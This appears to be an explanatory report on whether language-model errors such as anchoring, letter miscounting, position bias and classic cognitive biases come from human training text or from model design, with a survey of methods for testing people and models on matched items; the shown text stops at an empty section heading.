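# Which AI failures are inherited human errors, and which come from the system's design

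## What does it mean for an AI error to be inherited or structural?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing, most of it by people. Some of their mistakes also appear in psychology experiments on people, while others are ones that hardly any literate adult would make. The source of a mistake is often unclear, but it determines whether fixing the mistake requires changing the training text, for example to remove a prejudice, or changing the system's design.

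Anchoring is an example of an error that people also make. People who have just seen an irrelevant number tend to give estimates closer to it, an effect that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) tests for it in four open models by placing a sentence about a number on a slot machine before an unrelated factual question. For a question whose correct answer was 27 days, the slot machine showed 15 or 49. Across the 100 questions, low numbers lowered all four models' answers and high numbers raised them.

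Miscounting letters looks like a structural error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although there is only one. We can't conclude from appearance alone that models picked up anchoring from people or that the miscount comes from their design. Testing these explanations requires some idea of how the models work.

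### How a language model learns

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, before a language model processes it. The model receives a number for each token instead of its letters. DEEPSEEK is split into D, EEP, SEE and K, so the model's input doesn't directly show how EEP and SEE are spelled.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token with a weighted average of information from the tokens it can draw on. Most chatbot models add a causal mask, a rule that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. This rule gives earlier tokens more influence. For example, the fifth token draws on the first directly, and again through the second, third and fourth, which have already absorbed some of it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in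 Transformers*, proved that in a simplified network of this kind, the first token's influence displaces that of all the others as the number of layers grows. A network's architecture is its fixed design, as distinct from the data it learns from.

Training adjusts the network to do better on a training objective, which is whatever the training rewards. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the objective is to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The quantity to minimise is

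−Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the total and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. As Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, point out, every term in this sum rewards agreement with the text and none refers to truth. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, through example instructions, human ratings of its answers or other rewards.

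### Changing one thing and keeping the rest

An inherited error is one that a model learned from human text or ratings containing the same error. A structural error is one that the model's design produces, through its attention pattern, reading order or tokenizer, and that would remain even if the data were free of it. The tokenizer counts as design, even though its makers fit it to text beforehand, because the model cannot revise it. Researchers can test for inheritance by removing the error from the data and retraining the same design, and for a structural cause by changing the design and keeping the data.

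Cognitive scientists call the first experiment *controlled rearing*, which *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) defines as manipulating the data while holding the model constant. In the 2023 BabyLM challenge, a competition for small models, the organisers instead fixed the training text and encouraged entrants to try different ways of learning from it.

Without some such change, claims about causes are hard to test. One version of the structural view holds that a defect in the data becomes an error only by passing through some component of the model. Sadi and colleagues object that no result could contradict this, since every output passes through every component. They instead tested a claim that could fail, that the rate of an error depends on the component when the data is fixed. They compared Pythia, a family of models built on attention, with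 Mamba, a family that replaces attention with a running summary of the text. Both had learned from the same text with the same tokenizer. On 200 obscure factual questions, the largest model of each family got 3 right. When the researchers planted a false statement in the text before an easier question, Pythia repeated it on 650 of 666 items and Mamba on 566. The design made no visible difference to recall, although a small difference might not show up when both models score so low. It did affect how readily a model repeated a planted falsehood. The two families differ in more than attention, so this effect can only be attributed to the design as a whole.

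Letter tasks look like the safest candidate for a structural cause, but the same kind of swap gives a less clear answer here. Removing the tokenizer gives a model access to the letters, though it still has to learn how to use them. Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, trained two small models on the same text in the same order, one with a tokenizer and one that reads bytes, which for English amount to single characters. With a few examples in the prompt, the two did not differ significantly at counting, reversing and locating letters, scoring 20.8% for bytes and 17.8% for tokens. The byte model pulled ahead, by 53.7% to 40.0%, only after both had the same extra training on such tasks. The comparison used one pair of models and a single run of each. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, found a far larger gap on word manipulation,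 above 99% against 70–81%, again after training that included similar tasks. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that a much larger model, after being converted to bytes, still scored only 25–37% at counting and locating Chinese characters, up from 6–23%.

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) cautions that if a change to one stage of a system lowers the average error rate, this shows that the error is sensitive to that change, but not that the stage is its only cause.

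### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory wants to know why its model favours whichever option comes first in a list. It prepares two sets of training text. One is ordinary human writing, in which people also favour the first option. The other is the same writing with those choices rewritten so that order makes no difference. The laboratory trains two designs on each set, one with a causal mask and one without, and scores each of the four models for bias from 0 (order has no effect) to 1 (the largest possible effect).

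| | Causal mask | No mask |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Rewritten text | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Rewriting the text lowers the score by 0.40 with the mask and by 0.30 without it, so the average data effect is 0.35. Removing the mask lowers the score by 0.30 on ordinary text and by 0.20 on rewritten text, so the average architecture effect is 0.25. The data effect is 0.10 larger with the mask, and this difference is the interaction. The score of 0.60 therefore has an inherited part of 0.30, which ordinary text produces without the mask, and a structural part of 0.20, which the mask produces on rewritten text. The remaining 0.10 appears only when ordinary text and the mask are combined, and it can't be attributed to either one alone.

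A laboratory that ran only one of these comparisons would be misled. Cleaning the masked model's text removes two thirds of its bias, so the architecture seems to cause the remaining third. But removing the mask instead cuts the bias by half. If the table had shown 0.60 in the top left corner and zero everywhere else, either change alone would have eliminated the bias, and two teams that each tested a different change could both have concluded that they had found the cause.

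Wu and colleagues ran experiments close to this on small networks with artificial data. Each network saw eight labelled items and then a query, and had to give the label of the item that matched. In one set of runs, the match was equally likely to appear in any position. Adding layers still shifted accuracy toward items near the start, an effect of the architecture, since the data favoured no position. The researchers then skewed the data so that the match always came first or last, and the resulting bias depended on the network's design. A network with a causal mask and no other position information picked up the skew at the start but missed it at the end. Networks that also received explicit position markers picked it up at both ends and did worst in the middle.

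### Why resemblance is weak evidence

Favouring the first option also shows how an error can be human-like without being inherited. People give extra weight to early items because of how their memory and attention work, while a causal mask gives early tokens extra weight through arithmetic. Both could produce the same score on the same test without the model having learned the bias from people. Even two models can produce the same error in different ways. Owusu and colleagues traced anchoring inside two model families and found that the signal ran mostly through the middle and later layers of Qwen and through earlier layers of Llama. Post-training left the signal in much the same layers in each family but changed which connections mattered most. Both families could still have learned anchoring from human text, because the layers a signal runs through don't show where the model learned it.

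A test may also have been in the model's training data. Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, discusses a famous puzzle in which people rate "Linda is a feminist bank teller" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller", although the first statement cannot logically be more likely than the second. The language model GPT-3 made the same mistake, and Ong considers it difficult to say why. The mistake may have been in the training data, which outsiders cannot inspect for commercial models. Researchers use the term "contamination" when training data contains a test or discussion of it.

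Ong is even more wary of arguments from failure, because a newer model may succeed and overturn them. Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK is an example. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and counts the Ds correctly, although it also reads tokens.

An error can come from the data without being a human error. When the same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Presumably nobody had ever written any of them down as his birthday. The model had too little information and produced something of the right form. Their analysis implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthday facts wrong. More mentions would help, so the data are part of the cause, but there was no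 human mistake to copy. When a model repeats a popular misconception, by contrast, the text does contain the error. A data effect in a table like the one above therefore doesn't prove that an error was inherited. Proving that requires finding the error in the training text.

The stage at which an error enters is a separate question from whether it is inherited or structural. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, and finetuned each on the same two sets of example instructions. Across 32 biases, the results grouped more by pretrained model than by instruction set. But OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and in the details of their training objective as well as in their text, so this result does not show that the biases come from human text. Pretraining one design on several corpora would separate these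 causes, but Itzhak and colleagues set that option aside as "costly and unrealistic". Errors can also be inherited in post-training, where human raters may reward answers that share their biases.

### The place of the training objective

In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) name three root causes of cognitive bias in language models. Pretraining data contain linguistic patterns that reflect human errors. Architecture, including the causal mask, predisposes a model to order-based biases regardless of the data. Alignment training, the part of post-training meant to fit a model's behaviour to what people want, amplifies biases when the human raters are biased. In this report's terms, biases from the data and the ratings are inherited, and only those from the architecture are structural.

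The training objective is missing from that list, although the same part of the survey cites work that blames next-token prediction for other weaknesses, such as sticking to a learned pattern after the context has changed. The case for adding it rests largely on a proof by Kalai and colleagues. They assume training text with no false statements in it at all. They then use the model as a judge of whether a statement is valid, counting as valid anything to which it gives more than a certain probability, and show that

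error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ.

The misjudgement rate is the share of mistakes the judge makes on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. Miscalibration, δ, is roughly the gap between the probability the model assigns to the statements it rates likely and the share of real text those statements make up. Pretraining tends to push δ toward zero, because a model with a large gap could lower its loss by simply rescaling its probabilities. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If the misjudgement rate is 10% and δ is negligible, at least 19% of the model's answers will be wrong.

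The proof does not depend on attention, the causal mask or predicting one word at a time. Errors of this kind could remain after both changes in the two-by-two table, a cleaner text and a different network, so they are neither inherited nor structural. A system can avoid them by answering from a fixed list and otherwise replying "I don't know", but it would then poorly match the distribution of text that pretraining trains a model to reproduce.

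Experiments offer some indirect support. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), researchers trained three architectures on the same sequences in the same order, compared them with other models, and found that the models went through consistent phases of behaviour. All of them learned by predicting the next token, so their shared objective is one possible explanation.

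Rewards in post-training can add errors. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Most of the popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers this way, so tuning a model to do well on them encourages guessing, whether or not its training text contains human errors. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which show that its confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning (a form of post-training driven by rewards) and less closely afterwards. The architecture stayed the same, but post-training adds new data as well as new rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rewards.

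## How can people and models be given the same test?

Researchers need to know whether people and models make the same error under the same conditions before tracing it to human text or to a model's design. A matched test gives both the same items in the same wording and scores their answers in the same way. Tests of bias also need control items, which are the same questions without the misleading element. For example, a model that answers 60% after seeing an irrelevant high number might have given the same answer without seeing it.

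Test makers often skip testing people because they assume they know how people would answer. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, checked this assumption by giving 117 people items from nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as irony, social situations and moral judgement. On average, people agreed with the benchmarks' official answers only 69.7% of the time. One benchmark counts the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people rated it 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average, so a model that agreed with them would be marked wrong. These subjects leave room for opinion, so the gap would presumably be smaller in arithmetic.

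### Scoring a bias

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, wrote templates for 30 biases and used a language model to fill them in, which gave them 30,000 pairs of control and treatment items. In one anchoring pair, a marketing manager decides how much of a budget to put into promoting a new service on social media. The options run from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The model answers the two versions separately, without seeing its other answer. In its most common form, the bias score is

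k × (a₁ − a₂) ÷ max(a₁, a₂),

where a₁ is the control answer, a₂ is the treatment answer, and k is either +1 or −1 and sets the sign. Suppose a model chooses 40% without the anchor and 60% with it. Setting k to −1, so that a move toward the high anchor counts as positive, gives −1 × (40 − 60) ÷ 60 = 0.33. An unchanged answer would score 0, and a drop to 20% would score −0.5.

Dividing by the larger answer keeps the score between −1 and 1, but it gives equal shifts different scores. A rise from 10% to 30% scores 0.67, while a rise from 70% to 90% scores 0.22. A fuller version of the formula replaces each answer with its distance from a reference value. If the reference is the anchor, the distances in the example are 47 and 27, and with k at +1 the score becomes 20 ÷ 47 = 0.43. The same two answers can therefore score 0.33 or 0.43, so scores are comparable only when the settings match.

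Random answers can also look like bias. Malberg and colleagues tested a program that picked options at random. Its average score was close to 0 on every bias because shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. When they ignored the signs and averaged the sizes of the scores, it got 0.54, while the 20 language models got between 0.32 and 0.41. A large unsigned score may therefore only mean that a model's answers are erratic.

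Malberg and colleagues tested no people, so their scores alone cannot show that people and models share a bias. Someone who has just answered the control version will remember it, so researchers usually give the two versions to different groups of people and compare the averages. The models' answers then need to be averaged and compared in the same way.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

A person and a model who each get 70 out of 100 items right may have failed the same 30 items or largely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure the difference with error consistency, which is agreement beyond what chance would produce. They first calculate how often two unrelated respondents with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would both be right or both be wrong:

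chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

For two respondents at 70%, this is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. They then apply Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare human raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Both respondents score 70% in every row of this table.

| Both wrong | Both right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
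| 20 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 9 | 49 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 40 | 0.40 | −0.43 |

With only 100 items, two unrelated respondents could easily get a κ between about −0.2 and 0.2 by chance. κ is also of little use when both respondents are nearly perfect, because there are few errors to compare.

Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors of people and sixteen image-recognition networks that had to name the objects in altered pictures. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the consistency between people's errors and the networks' errors was close to zero. The networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were. This could be because the networks had all learned from the same collection of photographs, or because they had broadly similar designs. These networks are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

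Kappa only takes into account whether each answer is right or wrong. If a person gives the tempting wrong answer to a trick question and a model writes nonsense, kappa counts them as agreeing. A study of inherited errors therefore also has to compare which wrong answers people and models give, though even a perfect match would not establish the cause.

### Items the model has already seen

Famous psychology tests are all over the web, so a model can learn either the correct answers or the typical human mistakes from its training data, a problem called contamination. Researchers usually address this by writing new items with the same structure but different names, numbers and settings, as Malberg and colleagues did with their templates. This works less well if the model has learned to recognise the structure.

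New test items also need new human data, because a change meant to stop models from relying on memorised answers can make an item harder for people as well. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, cite an experiment in which people, too, did worse on altered versions of a classic test of reasoning about beliefs.

Hu and colleagues also describe "training away", a form of contamination that new items can prevent only for a while. Researchers publish an item that a commercial model fails, the company updates the model on that item, and the failure disappears. Hu and colleagues compare this to a multiplication program that only looks up answers in a table. Each time it fails, someone adds the missing product, which raises its score without teaching it to multiply. They recommend testing open models, which stay the same after release.

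### Option order and labels

In multiple-choice tests, a model may favour an option because of its position or label. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that this had distorted Takemoto's earlier study of moral preferences. The study used dilemmas in which a driverless car's brakes fail and someone will die whatever the car does. Each model had to say whether "Case 1" or "Case 2" was better. The groups at risk differed in number, age, species and other respects, and Takemoto inferred from the choices whom each model preferred to save.

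Oh and Demberg first reproduced the results for Llama 2, a small open model from Meta. They then changed the answer labels to "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the 50,000 dilemmas. The model now almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and its apparent moral preferences almost entirely reversed.

The dilemmas were unbalanced, so a preference for a label could look like a moral preference. The options that favoured the larger group, older people over younger ones, and pets over humans were each Case 1 about three quarters of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to have all three preferences.

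The remedy is counterbalancing, or making each kind of content appear equally often in each place. Oh and Demberg rebuilt the dilemmas this way. One version of the open model OLMo chose Case 2 in 99% of them, and its results now correctly showed almost no preference on many of the dimensions. To separate the effect of position from that of the label, a study needs four versions of each item, combining both orders of the content with both orders of the labels.

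Counterbalancing corrects the average but doesn't make individual answers reliable. On the balanced dilemmas, changing the labels from cases to letters changed 53% of answers from Llama 2, 38% from Mistral 7B, 36% from Llama 3 8B and 20% from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Oh and Demberg also varied punctuation and phrasing, making 16 versions in total, and the largest model gave the same answer in all 16 for only 12.6% of the dilemmas. Error consistency calculated from one version would therefore partly reflect the effect of that version's wording.

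As a control, the models also had to choose between killing people and sparing them. Llama 3.1 70B chose to spare them 99.7% of the time when the options were presented as cases and 97.7% when they were lettered, so it could handle both formats. Llama 2 fell from 91% with cases to 53% with letters, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its instability on the dilemmas may therefore come partly from trouble with lettered options.

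Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot reason about such dilemmas. The results for the larger models also fit a milder explanation, that small influences tip the answer when the options are closely balanced. People might change some of their answers too, but Oh and Demberg did not test people on the relabelled dilemmas. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the percentages may differ for current ones.

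### Abilities that the format hides

A model can also fail a test that requires something besides the ability it measures. Psychologists who study children call these extra requirements task demands. A toddler may understand a word long before they can say it, so a test that requires speech would underestimate what the toddler knows.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open models in more and less demanding formats. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the right answer is $1.50. In the more demanding format, the model had to write an answer. In the less demanding one, they compared the probabilities it gave to $3 and $1.50. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct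 or compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences.

Models generally scored better in the less demanding formats, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. Statistical tests supported this trend for three of the four abilities, but not for puzzles like the one about the coat. Hu and Frank also followed one model through its training and found that its abilities appeared earlier in the less demanding formats. None of these models had gone through post-training, so the gaps may be smaller in today's assistants.

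Task demands can hide errors as well as abilities. The smallest model that Malberg and colleagues tested had surprisingly low bias scores, but it also failed to choose an option in a third of the tests. Researchers can detect this problem by adding control items that have the same demands but no trap.

However, making a test less demanding for a model can also make it less like the test people take. Researchers can read a probability for each answer from an open model, but not from a person. Choosing between fixed answers is closer to a task both can do, although it reveals the possible answers. Using both formats at least shows whether the difference between people and models depends on the format.

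### One model, many runs

Chatbots choose their words with some randomness, so a researcher can ask the same question 100 times and get 100 answers. These all come from one network with one training history, so they are not equivalent to answers from 100 people. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term "pseudoreplication" for analysing them as independent participants. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) says this inflates the effective sample size and makes the results look more certain than they are.

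Suppose a model gives the biased answer in 70 of 100 runs. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. This is the uncertainty in how often one model gives that answer to one prompt, and it doesn't measure how much other models would differ. For a claim about language models in general, the relevant sample size is the number of models, and even that overstates the evidence if several come from the same developer.

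*A validity-guided workflow* recommends that a study with only a few models limit its claims to those models and base any wider conclusion on a large sample of independent items. Items can also be near-copies of each other. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a matched test of illusions about time, uses 6,684 pairs of scenarios built from only 115 templates. Its statistical analysis treats scenarios from the same template as related and separately accounts for differences between individual people, between models and between presentation orders.

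Repeated runs of a model also tend to vary less than people do, which can exaggerate a bias. Psychologists often report an effect as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers are. If an anchor raises both people's and a model's estimates by 10 points, but the standard deviation is 20 for people and 5 for the model, the effect is 0.5 for people and 2 for the model. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that in earlier replications of psychology experiments, models often showed larger effects than people, and sometimes significant effects where the original studies had found none. The smaller spread in models' answers may be part of the reason.

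Ong asks whether a model's answers resemble those of one person or an average over many people. If they resemble an average, even a thousand runs would not reproduce the disagreements in a crowd. Some studies turn off a model's randomness to make their results repeatable, but Ong argues for sampling many answers and analysing their distribution. Ying and colleagues also recommend comparing the full spread of answers from people and models, because a majority vote hides disagreement.

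### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished what someone knows (competence) from what they do (performance). A native speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall, and to drop toys only because they lack the motor control to hold on to them.

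Firestone suggests giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. One experiment gave people a machine limit. Image-recognition networks had confidently labelled meaningless patterns as objects such as crossword puzzles, but they could only answer with labels from a fixed list. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Part of what had looked like a strange perceptual error therefore came from the answer format.

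The same distinction can excuse almost any failure. When people fail a reasoning test, a defender can say they were tired or not paying attention. When a model fails, a defender can say the researchers didn't find the right prompt, an objection Ong also notes. Either excuse may be true. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people, unlike algorithms, tire over many trials, and Hu and Frank's results show that the format of a question can hide what a model knows. But researchers often accept only one of these excuses. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) warns that using humans as the reference point can distort how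 researchers interpret their results.

A fair study has to apply the same rules to people and models. If it discards people who fail an attention check, it should also discard answers from models that fail an equivalent control item. If it tries ten prompts and reports the model's best score, it should give people a comparable chance to benefit from clearer instructions.

If an obstacle of this kind explains a failure, the failure should also shrink once the obstacle is removed. Researchers once thought that chimpanzees might fail to learn language only because they cannot produce the sounds of speech. They taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. In a similar example from Firestone, nine image-recognition networks learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but stayed at or near chance when judging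 whether two shapes were the same. Because the networks had handled the same kind of picture and the same way of answering in the first task, Firestone attributes their failure in the second to a real difference in ability.

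## Do models share the classic biases of human judgement?

Language models show many of the biases that psychologists have found in people, but the biases and their strength vary greatly between models. The earliest tests reused famous psychology problems. In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave some to GPT-3 and found several human-like errors. Hagendorff and colleagues later reported that intuitive errors common in earlier GPT models had weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) interprets this as an early sign that post-training changes a model's biases.

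Many of the early mistakes were unlike human errors. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) cites a study of GPT-3.5 in which many wrong answers came from faulty arithmetic or from a conclusion that didn't fit the model's own correct reasoning. The 2026 paper also repeated classic tests on the latest commercial models, which no longer made the errors reported earlier. They may have improved because the tests were in their training data, so larger studies tend to use new test questions.

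### Large batteries of new items

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates for eight biases. They filled each template with 25 sets of details and worded each result in five ways, from bare to very detailed, which gave 27,500 prompts. They collected more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models. In their example of framing bias, a model chooses between two surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second counts as biased, because 17% of that surgeon's patients die.

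Averaged over the eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model. The share also differed widely between biases. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, gave the biased answer to 84% of the framing questions but only 1% of those on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In the Qwen2.5 family, the biased share fell as model size increased, from 57% at 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 31% at 32 billion, but was still 31% at 72 billion.

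It is hard to say how much of this is bias. Knipper and colleagues did not compare the answers with control items, so some of the small models' high scores may come from guessing. A model that picked at random between one biased and one unbiased answer would score 50%. Some of the "biased" answers are also defensible. One item asked whether Benjamin, who had tattoos and casual clothes, or the formally dressed James was more likely to be a photographer. Gemma 2 9B chose Benjamin, but the study's unbiased answer was that it could be either. If photographers dress casually more often than other people do, Benjamin is the better guess.

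Malberg and colleagues used paired items, which handle guessing better because random answers average out to a score near 0. Averaged across 20 models, most of the 30 biases they tested ran in the same direction as in humans. Framing scored 0.41, anchoring 0.39 and loss aversion (weighting losses more than equal gains) 0.33. Individual models differed widely. Anchoring ranged from −0.05 for WizardLM-2 7B to 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku, and the bandwagon effect (following the majority) from 0.01 for Mistral Small to 0.80 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Unlike Knipper and colleagues, Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and its overall bias.

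The models showed a strong reverse of two human biases. People tend to leave things as they are (status quo bias), and investors tend to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it (the disposition effect). On both tests, the models leaned toward change, which suggests that they don't simply reproduce typical human choices. One possible reason is that models learn from what people write, and people who write about management may recommend change more often than they choose it. This is a guess that we can't confirm from the scores.

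Neither battery included human participants. An answer counted as human-like if it went in the direction psychologists had found in people, so the scores can't show whether a model is more biased than a person. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) used the most common human answers from older experiments. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) estimated human choices from ratings that other researchers had collected. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026) recruited its own participants.

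### Current reasoning models

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering. Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive thinking that slower deliberation can override. If a model's reasoning works the same way, more of it should reduce bias. Kraishan tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Qwen3. Kraishan used 30 of Malberg and colleagues' items, five for each of six biases, and capped the reasoning models at 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 reasoning tokens.

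The token limits had little effect on how much the models reasoned. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whatever the limit, and Claude averaged at most 620. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% and 52% of their answers, respectively. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model used, and found no reliable decline in bias as token use rose in any model. Reasoning models scored 0.031 higher for bias, on a scale from 0 to 1, than matched models that answered without reasoning. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.010 to 0.074, so there may be no difference. Much longer reasoning might still reduce bias, since the test could not cover lengths that the models did not produce.

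Of the six biases, only anchoring ran in the human direction. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing project because of past spending) had negative scores in all seven models, although only the framing result was statistically reliable. The negative scores are surprising because Malberg and colleagues found clearly positive averages for framing and loss aversion with the same benchmark. Newer models may behave differently, or five items may be too few for a reliable result.

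The difference could also come from the scoring. Kraishan's formula reverses the order of subtraction in Malberg and colleagues' bias score and multiplies by the benchmark's direction setting, k. Kraishan states that positive scores mean a shift in the human direction, but if the formula uses the benchmark's original k values, some signs would be reversed. This wouldn't affect the finding about longer reasoning, which uses only the size of the scores.

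Current models also show anchoring in medical cases, where it means sticking to a first impression despite contrary evidence. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* reports rates of 26.4% for GPT-5.1, 23.6% for Grok 4, 22.2% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 6.9% for DeepSeek R1. The two DeepSeek models share a base model and differ mainly in post-training, which suggests that later training can change how much a model anchors. Their post-training differed in both data and method, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

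Some disagreement between such studies is to be expected. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes 2,430 versions of an anchoring test, combining nine models with different personas, anchors, questions and rules for discarding outliers. The paper aims to show how such choices can lead researchers to different conclusions about the same bias.

### Preferences and beliefs

Bini and colleagues found that a model can become more human-like on one kind of question while becoming more rational on another. They asked twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, released between 2022 and 2024, sixteen questions from older experiments, and collected 100 answers to each question from each model. Six questions were about preferences, such as how much risk to accept, and the other ten were about beliefs, such as how likely an event is.

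In one preference question, the model receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In a separate scenario, it receives $2,000 and then chooses between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both scenarios, the certain option leaves it with $1,500 and the gamble leaves it with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option when the options are described as gains and gamble when they are described as losses. This violates expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice, in which only the final outcomes and their probabilities matter.

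GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made the typical human choices in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B chose the certain option in both scenarios every time. The table gives each model's percentage of human-like answers on all six preference questions.

| Bias | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution with gains, risk with losses | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
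| Loss aversion | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Misweighting of probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow framing (judging a choice in isolation) | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ambiguity aversion (avoiding unknown odds) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hyperbolic discounting (extra impatience about the present) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B each gave mostly human-like answers to three of the six questions, which would make them look equally human by count, but only two of those questions were the same. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 gave opposite answers on narrow framing and hyperbolic discounting, even though all three models learned from large amounts of human text.

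Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five. Bini and colleagues then compared each large model with an older and a smaller model from the same company. The next table shows the estimated differences in percentage points.

| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
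|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer minus older | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Larger minus smaller | −33 | +22 | +24 | −16 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the 22-point increase in human-like preferences with model size. The evidence on preferences comes from only six questions. Companies have kept many of their models' sizes secret, so the comparison by size relies partly on unofficial estimates. The questions come from well-known experiments, so newer models may have learned the right answers about probability from their training data.

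Two less familiar tasks gave broadly similar results. In one, models forecast the next values of a random series from its graph. Each value equalled a fraction ρ of the previous one plus random noise. Smaller models' forecasts, like people's, implied too high a value of ρ, as if each movement would last longer than it did. Larger models were close to correct one step ahead, but showed the human error five steps ahead. Telling them more about how the series worked made their one-step forecasts worse, although it had made no difference to people. In the other task, models decided how much to invest in a stock after seeing its price chart. The larger models' decisions depended more on the visually striking parts of the chart, as people's do.

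### What each explanation of bias predicts

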